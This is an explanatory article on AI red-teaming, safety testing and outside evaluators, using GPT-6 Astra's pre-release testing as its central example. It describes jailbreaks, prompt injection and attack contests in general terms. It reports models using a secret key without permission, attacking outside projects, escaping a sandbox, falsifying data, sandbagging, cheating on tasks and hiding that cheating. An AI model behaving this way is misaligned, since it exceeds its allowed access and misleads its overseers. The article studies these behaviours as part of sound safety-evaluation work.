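# Industry AI red-teaming and government requirements for safety testing

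## What is AI red-teaming, and who takes part in it?

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system, with its developer's agreement, to find ways of making it cause harm. A red-teamer might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, or trick an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer for its user) into leaking files, and then tell the developer what worked. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of this testing with their own staff. They also hire specialist firms, give nonprofit and government testers early access, and pay members of the public who find flaws. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Governments have taken more interest since 2023, and some now require developers to test their models or publish their results, while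 some test models themselves.

### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in red-teaming stands for the enemy. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy's, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators probe classified systems as an enemy would. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" to test their own defences in much the same way.

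In all these settings the red team works for the side it attacks and produces a report that the defenders can act on. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of how criminals and states might misuse AI, proposed red-teaming in the field some years before the public had chatbots that would answer almost any question. It described the practice as especially suitable for AI-assisted hacking and for the study of inputs that fool machine-learning systems.

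### What changed when the target became a language model

A red team that attacks a computer network tries to break in, but one that attacks a chatbot may do no hacking at all. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a 2023 article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that chatbot testers mostly type ordinary sentences and succeed when the model produces something its developer meant it to withhold. A network intruder steals data or damages a system, whereas a chatbot can do harm with words alone, for instance by giving someone false legal advice, defaming a real person or explaining how to make a poison, while every computer involved runs as designed. CSET called the first kind of concern security and the second safety, and warned that testing by prompts tends to cover safety and neglect security. Thieves can still steal a model or tamper with the data that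 goes into it.

The other difference is that a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request nineteen times and then answer it. A conventional software flaw, once found, tends to work every time. A single success or failure therefore proves less against a language model than it would against a network. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the organisers of a red-teaming contest at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference counted an input as a flaw only if entrants showed that it was statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

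Testers therefore report rates. Gray Swan, a testing firm, publishes the chance that a single attempt will break a model's protections against chemical-weapons requests. In November 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten attempts, that is about 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers ban accounts that keep trying. Even so, a rate means little unless the tester also gives the number of attempts.

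The term has become narrower in some uses and broader in others. CSET's analysts found in 2024 that people in the field mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean adversarial testing with prompts. Majumdar and colleagues criticize this narrowing, arguing that military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, while AI companies attack a finished model and overlook the people, software and business decisions around it. The definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, covers nearly every kind of safety test, because it includes "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) suggests that testers specify what they are attacking, what sort of adversary they are imitating, which weakness they are looking for and what counts as success. Without those details, readers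 learn very little from a company's statement that it red-teamed its model.

### Four kinds of check, and one pathogen

Suppose someone asks a model for help producing a dangerous pathogen. Developers and outsiders can check four separate things about that request, and public discussion often calls all four red-teaming.

A **capability evaluation** tests what a model could do if nothing restricted it. Testers often reduce or remove its safeguards, which are anything that stops it from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Biologists then judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty",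 that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

That finding does not show whether a member of the public could get the help, a question that **red-teaming** addresses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research must apply to use Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that read inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. Classifiers can miss harmful content or block harmless content, and Anthropic accepted that those on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests to get a wider safety margin.

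A red-teamer looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats the safeguards across many different harmful requests. An attacker who has one could ask a series of questions about a pathogen without finding a new trick for each. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four frontier models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

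Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its safeguards don't mean much without each other. A jailbreak of a model that knows little biology gives little help to a poisoner, while the safety of a very capable model depends on its safeguards. Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at release and in later monitoring, so that a single failure is not enough to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A red team that gets past the refusal training may still be blocked by a classifier, so its result is hard to interpret unless it records which safeguards were switched on.

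A **bug bounty** is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published conditions. These outsiders may try the same attack on the pathogen safeguards as a hired red team would. Unlike with a hired team, the developer need not choose the attackers in advance, and it pays them for success rather than for their time.

In an **audit**, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its own rules or the law require. Many developers have a safety framework, which is a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to respond to any they find. For example, if the framework requires certain safeguards on any model that could help with a known pathogen, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests, what the results were, and whether the safeguards were working on release day. The auditor may not need to prompt the model at all. A developer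 with weak rules could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

In practice, some outside assessments come close to auditing. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" work, in which outsiders rerun a developer's tests, review its methods or follow its reasoning from test results to the decision to release. However, the Forum's account of outside assessments does not cover broader auditing or checks of legal compliance.

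In the pathogen example the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection, another important kind of attack, the user is more often the victim. An attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI agent reads it and follows it as if it came from the user. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the success rate of such attacks at about 50% when the attacker gets ten attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, success rates were declining as developers got better at training models to resist attack.

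### GPT-4, the White House and DEF CON

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was an early and influential case of outside testing before release. The company began recruiting testers in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually brought in more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They worked in rounds, first testing early versions with few safeguards and then versions with more, and OpenAI adjusted the model between rounds. It published the findings in the *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results.

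The testers put a set of questions about weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It could identify mutations that alter how harmful a pathogen is. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and many of its answers, especially the longer ones, were too vague or inaccurate to use. Most of this was capability evaluation in the sense given above, although OpenAI called everyone involved a red-teamer. The company admitted using the term loosely and said it was working towards clearer language, partly to avoid giving false assurance.

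The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, separately tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it found them favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.

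On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming before all major public releases, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, self-replication and social harms such as discrimination. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, and public reports that include the results of adversarial testing. Most of them already ran red-team exercises in-house, but according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the agreement by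 all of them to let outside experts test their systems before release was new.

The promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 itself. The companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same subjects. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A presidential order later that year required some developers to give the government their red-team results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

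In August 2023, three weeks after the announcement, members of the public red-teamed AI models at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The nonprofit groups AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, which White House science staff had helped to design. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the models' makers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks. The most popular task was to extract a hidden credit card number. Others included getting a model to make arithmetic errors or to produce false claims about voting rights or a person's reputation.

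According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days and submitted 6,384 of them as successes. Judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not match their own totals.) This percentage does not measure how often the models failed, because contestants chose their tasks and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. The data also cannot be used to rank the companies. According to the final report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the outputs carried no vendor labels, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete services with extra protections.

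Its most useful finding was that the approaches that worked best were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Someone who mentions their opinions while chatting with a model may unintentionally lead it to confirm a falsehood. The models mostly matched users' tone and did not push aggressive users towards more extreme positions. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, an account from the White House science office, Mislove (2023) writes that the event showed outside red-teaming could work at scale and could expose bias and privacy failures as well as security flaws.

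### Who takes part

The cast has grown since then, and its members often play more than one part. Gray Swan publishes its own benchmarks and also invites the public to attack models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported prize money of $300,000. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, tested Anthropic's model before the September 2026 release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reportedly did not get to. It was the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The question of who should pay for outside testing is also unsettled, and the Frontier Model Forum counts sustainable funding among the things the field has still to work out.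 Individual contracts vary, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Participant | What it does | Who pays it | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Tests its own models, builds the safeguards, decides on release | Its customers and investors | Its own management; the public, through system cards; authorities where the law requires |
| Testing firm (Gray Swan) | Attacks models for clients; may also run contests or publish benchmarks | Usually the developer; sponsors, for contests | The client; the public, for its own benchmarks |
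| Nonprofit evaluator (METR, FAR.AI) | Tests capabilities or safeguards by its own methods | Mainly donors and grant-makers | The developer; the public, as far as any agreement allows |
| Bounty platform (HackerOne, Bugcrowd) | Recruits researchers, handles reports and payments | The developer | The developer |
| Independent researcher | Looks for flaws through bounties and contests, or unasked | The developer or contest organiser, for accepted findings; otherwise often nobody | The developer, directly or through a platform |
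| Government institute (UK AISI; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI) | Tests models, often before release and by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Its own government and the developer; sometimes the public |
| Regulator | Enforces legal duties to test or disclose | Mainly taxpayers | Its government or legislature |

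## Which tests do AI developers run themselves, and which do they hand to others?

Developers do most of their safety testing themselves. They run the tests that accompany training and the automated attacks that need a lot of computing power, and they decide whether to release the model. Outsiders tend to come in when the model is almost finished, to measure a particular danger or attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both internal and external tests, so that model's release on 3 September 2026 is a useful example.

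### GPT-6 Astra, from checkpoint to launch

OpenAI first had to decide whether its own staff could safely use Astra. After earlier models misbehaved while attempting very hard hacking exercises, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company tightened its controls on training and testing. It added more controls once it suspected that Astra would be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints (the saved versions of a model in development) and monitored the model whenever it was used with tools. An alarm calls in staff who can shut the work down. Before employees could use a new version for coding, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits its users and developer set. OpenAI paused any work that didn't yet meet these rules.

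Capability evaluations supplied the evidence for the risk ratings. In biology, OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known weapon, and Astra exceeded the warning threshold on three. One used 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, written by specialists for the nonprofit SecureBio. Astra scored 56%, above the threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On another test, Astra initially scored 63%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training cannot hide what a model knows, which raised the score to 90%, above the threshold of 80%. OpenAI also ran four tests of whether Astra could help an expert create a new threat, partly on a "helpful-only" version that answers any request. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four.

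SecureBio then tested Astra, with access to the helpful-only version and to versions with the production classifiers off. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, excluding questions it refused. That is close to OpenAI's own figure, so in this case the outside test worked as a check on the internal one.

The internal and external cybersecurity results matched less closely. OpenAI's staff set Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and they could supervise it but not give it ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to defeat a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, a security firm, found in its own tests that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor,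 GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so the rating relies heavily on experiments that only OpenAI ran. Those experiments produced the more alarming results, and the rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards.

To test alignment, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read workplace messages without permission.

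Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. For two of those days it could run tests in bulk and read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples contained a remark from Astra that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing time was so short and the model showed so much awareness of being tested.

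UK AISI got a more worrying result when it simulated a hacking exercise in which the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't cover internet access, and still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the rules forbade it more explicitly.

OpenAI's automated red team then attacked the safeguards, using old jailbreaks, variations on them and searches for new ones. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly eight days on 1,000 chips, not counting the computing power used by the attacking models. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but the searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI also reported that Astra, without the surrounding classifiers, refused 91.5% of requests in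 a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Four private red-teaming firms, which OpenAI does not name, also attacked the safeguards through a special interface that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which require a method to both unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the task well. Gray Swan tested the model against 1,810 prompt injection attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

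The results went into an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on that report, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The system card contains a summary, without details that might help attackers.

Testing continued after the launch. On 29 September OpenAI released "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra and can read their users' email. An automated attacker sent them 16,600 malicious emails in simulated inboxes and never succeeded. Human red-teamers, some of them from outside the company, did find weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and when they asked for permission. OpenAI changed the rules on permission and retested some of the scenarios. (It may have run the automated attacks after those changes, so the two results do not show that people make better attackers.)

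The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a clearer example of outsiders changing a model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit received access on 26 October and sent its first findings on 30 October. With the biology classifiers off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening that companies apply to DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release versions had refused them all. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new one with classifiers off refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

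Versions with full production safeguards had blocked all these requests from the start, so the flaw would not have given ordinary users an easy way to get this help. The flaw still mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for approved researchers. In either case, the model's own refusals would be the main protection left.

### Why so much stays inside

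One reason developers run some tests themselves is their access to internal information. OpenAI's automated attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, so they could identify why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. Another reason is secrecy, because some tests use material that OpenAI won't hand over freely, such as 41 real bugs from its research experiments or detailed scenarios in which someone turns a pathogen into a weapon. OpenAI showed the weapon scenarios to a few trusted outsiders for comment but did not publish them.

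Computing power matters because few testing organisations could pay for hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on one model. Speed matters most during training, when developers produce new checkpoints and need to know quickly whether each is safe to use. An outside team that needs a contract, secure access and time to learn the system is poorly suited to that work.

Giving outside testers access to a powerful model also carries risk. During outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. In-house testing can also go wrong, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

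Developers can remove some of these barriers by lending computing power or opening up their systems, but secrecy and speed are harder to get around. OpenAI gave the four red-teaming firms some access to its systems. It reported that seeing which layer had blocked an attempt let the firms look for weak points far more systematically than they could have through the ordinary product.

Outsiders can also contribute data to tests that developers run themselves. For one in-house biology test of Astra, an academic supplied unpublished measurements of how bat coronaviruses enter cells, and OpenAI asked the model to predict the results. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), describes a similar test built on 21 private results from seven academics. Unpublished data are useful because the model cannot have memorised the answers from its training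 material.

### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a capability. SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo evaluated Astra this way. OpenAI may give such teams early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, some of its own results, or access to the chain of thought. Seeing the chain of thought can help them catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish.

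Expert probing relies more on judgement. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to invent biological scenarios, work through them with a helpful-only model, and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. A specialist working through a whole task can tell whether the model's answers would get anybody past the step where beginners fail, while a fixed set of questions may show only that the model can supply a fact.

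OpenAI separates this from red-teaming, which it describes as stress-testing particular safeguards and producing data for future evaluations. Its account of GPT-4 used "red-teaming" more broadly.

In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's experiments without repeating them. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it planned to publish. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI therefore tested the worst case by trying to fine-tune gpt-oss (train it further on chosen material) to the "High" danger level in biology or cybersecurity, as a malicious user might.

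Over several weeks, OpenAI showed outside assessors records of its test runs and details of its fine-tuning method, and asked for recommendations. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their comments. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. It argued that a review made more sense than independent evaluation because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skills for such experiments, so outsiders working alone would probably have learned little about the worst case.

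That argument is reasonable, because a weak attempt at fine-tuning by an underfunded team could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. But a reviewer who only reads about an experiment has to trust that the developer carried it out as described. OpenAI could have lent outsiders enough computing power to check the results by repeating the most important runs on a smaller scale.

### What the industry thinks outside testing is for

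The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside work by purpose. The first purpose is confirmation, which covers the reruns and reviews described earlier, including the gpt-oss review. The Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. It reports that reruns often reveal errors in the original code, or scores that shift when the wording of a question changes slightly. However, reruns are expensive, and an exact repeat may be impossible because the model's answers vary.

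Robustness testing checks whether a safety claim still holds when it is tested by a different method. An outside team may design its own capability evaluation, as METR does for autonomous AI research, or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. A conclusion is stronger if several teams reach it by different methods. The Forum warns that the quality of such work varies and that few people have both testing skills and deep knowledge of a field such as virology. Even an expert red team may miss the most dangerous attack, which somebody may discover only after release.

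The Forum calls the remaining purpose "supplementation". The outsider provides knowledge or extra staff rather than checking the developer's claims. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer to use internally, or an outside firm might supply staff during a busy period before launch. A developer could truthfully describe such work as outside involvement, even though nobody independent had examined its conclusions.

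The Forum holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. It argues that internal teams know their systems and how they built them, while outsiders bring independence, specialist knowledge and fresh ideas. The Forum speaks for the developers, who have an interest in keeping control, but the Astra releases mostly support this view. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks in a system where four outside firms found none that met its criteria. SecureBio reported a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI fixed before launch.

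A more doubtful recommendation is that developers give assessors only the minimum information they need. This protects trade secrets and limits leaks, but the developer usually decides what the minimum is, and assessors may not know what to ask for until they have seen more.

### How the developers compare

A system card shows how much testing a company reports, which may differ from how much took place. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names five outside testers (the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan) and mentions four other firms without naming them. It gives detailed results for the five but says much less about the unnamed firms, whose work bears most directly on whether a criminal could misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute published more of its own results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came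 out.

Anthropic also combines inside and outside results. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research, and METR's testing was consistent with that. For Claude Opus 5, it reported five of its own cybersecurity evaluations alongside an exercise run by UK AISI. However, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company recently paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident that it blamed partly on failures in security controls. UK AISI also could not test Mythos 5.1. Restricting access to selected American organisations does not alone explain this, because the institute tested Mythos 5 despite such a restriction.

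The clearest comparisons for Google and xAI come from 2025 models, and both companies may test their newer models differently. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that UK AISI had received early access and that Apollo and the security firms Vaultis and Dreadnode had assessed the model independently. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month.

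DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its main models, as Meta did with its Llama series. Anyone with enough computing power can test these models without asking permission or signing a contract, and can publish whatever they find. In that respect they are more open to outside scrutiny than Astra or Claude. But most of this scrutiny comes after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and later studies can't replace it, even if there are many of them.

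### Is there enough time?

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

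The public dates support part of the complaint. OpenAI started recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 about seven months before release. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its first findings were due and 18 days before its final report, and OpenAI launched the model four days after that report. These figures are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4's testers joined in rounds and few can have worked for the full seven months. SecureBio had also tested earlier models and had already built its tests.

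OpenAI's answer also has some merit. Apollo could run one scenario 10,000 times in three days, which a team typing questions by hand could not have done in months. SecureBio found and reported a serious fault within four days, and OpenAI had an updated version ready a week later.

Automation helps much less when a result is puzzling. Apollo could count how often Astra mentioned being tested, but had little time to find out whether this changed the model's behavior. UK AISI had the same problem. Astra often suspected, sometimes correctly, that the simulated internet was fake. Its attacks on outside projects would be much less worrying if it made them only when it believed the projects were fake. UK AISI was still running experiments on this on the day OpenAI released the model.

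## Who are the outside testing firms, and on what terms do they work?

Few outside organisations test frontier models, and competing developers often use the same ones. SecureBio works for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that without technical standards their results were hard to compare. Some testers are businesses and others rely on donations. Nearly all need the developer's permission to access a model before release, so the developer has considerable influence over the terms.

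### Who sells what

Irregular and Gray Swan are specialist companies that test models for their developers. Irregular focuses on hacking. Developers include summaries of its results in their system cards, and it sometimes publishes a longer report, as it did for GPT-5. Gray Swan tests resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, runs attack contests with cash prizes, and publishes safety scores for models as they come out.

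METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of their most capable AI agents. Its best-known measurement, the "time horizon", is the length of the tasks an agent can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR also examines how developers monitor the agents they use internally, and in October 2026 it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026.

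SecureBio, another nonprofit, specialises in the risk of biological weapons. It tests new models and supplies tests to developers. OpenAI and SecureBio both used SecureBio's virology questions on GPT-6 Astra, so the close match between their results is only weak evidence that the questions measure the right thing.

Apollo Research began as a nonprofit and studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It publishes research and tests models before release. Its website also promotes its monitoring tool, Watcher.

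Security vendors serve a different market, and their tests have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Most companies that use AI never train a frontier model; they build products on someone else's. A bank that builds a customer-service agent, for example, might want to know whether it will give one customer another's balance, and testing the underlying model can't settle that. Lakera, which the security company Check Point agreed to buy in 2025, sells automated attacks on such products and a filter to block attacks. Promptfoo makes tools that software teams use to attack their own applications.

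### How a paid attack competition works

Testing firms can run contests in which many people test a system and only the best performers are paid. Gray Swan ran a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI hosted it with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which an AI agent had rules to follow, and defined success in each as getting the agent to take a chosen harmful action. In one, an attacker got an agent to open another patient's medical record. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the organisers released the scenarios in four waves and offered $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models without knowing which was which, so they could not choose a target by reputation.

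An attempt counted as a "break" if the agent did what its rules forbade. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) worked. Zou, Lin and colleagues, who wrote the paper on the contest for Gray Swan and UK AISI, list unauthorised access to data among the violations. Every model failed at least once, but the models faced an average of about 80,000 attempts each, and one with a much lower failure rate would also have failed at least once. The 3.4% success rate is more informative, because at that rate someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

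The organisers end up with a large stock of working attacks. In a talk later that year, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so an attack that a contestant finds on one company's model may help to test another's. Zou also argued that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks do not adapt to the target. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in that argument, but the argument fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, where old jailbreaks failed and a search for new ones succeeded.

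Gray Swan held a bigger contest, Hazard Hunt, from 16 to 27 November 2026. In it, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks. The overall break rate was 2.8% of attempts, ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a contestant who needed 20 messages to break a model would have one success in 20 attempts. The success rate per conversation could be much higher.

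Only 1,179 of the contestants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A contest's findings therefore depend heavily on whether it attracts a fairly small number of capable people, and a model's low break rate may partly mean that those people spent their time on other models. Prizes help attract them, and Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million over 19 contests since September 2024.

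### A public ranking of cheating

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The tracker uses attacks from Gray Swan's contests. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work with no attacker involved, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with whatever scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

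Scores for the 20 models varied widely, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so rates can differ nearly as much within one company as between companies.

Chance cannot explain a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could easily explain the difference between Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. The choice of scenarios also matters a lot when there are only 25. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, but an employer could guard against the first much more easily.

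*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the case for testing everyday tasks, which is that cheating on them signals worse trouble "in settings where the stakes are higher". That is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it. A high score is also stronger evidence of a problem than a low score is of its absence. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it. These attempts occurred during capability evaluations, which often involve tasks near the limit of what a model can do. A model may well cheat more when it cannot complete a task honestly, so cheating rates on ordinary tasks probably do not carry over to very hard ones.

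### What OpenAI's contracts require

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. Under the main excerpt, a tester may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and reveals nothing confidential. The tester must submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

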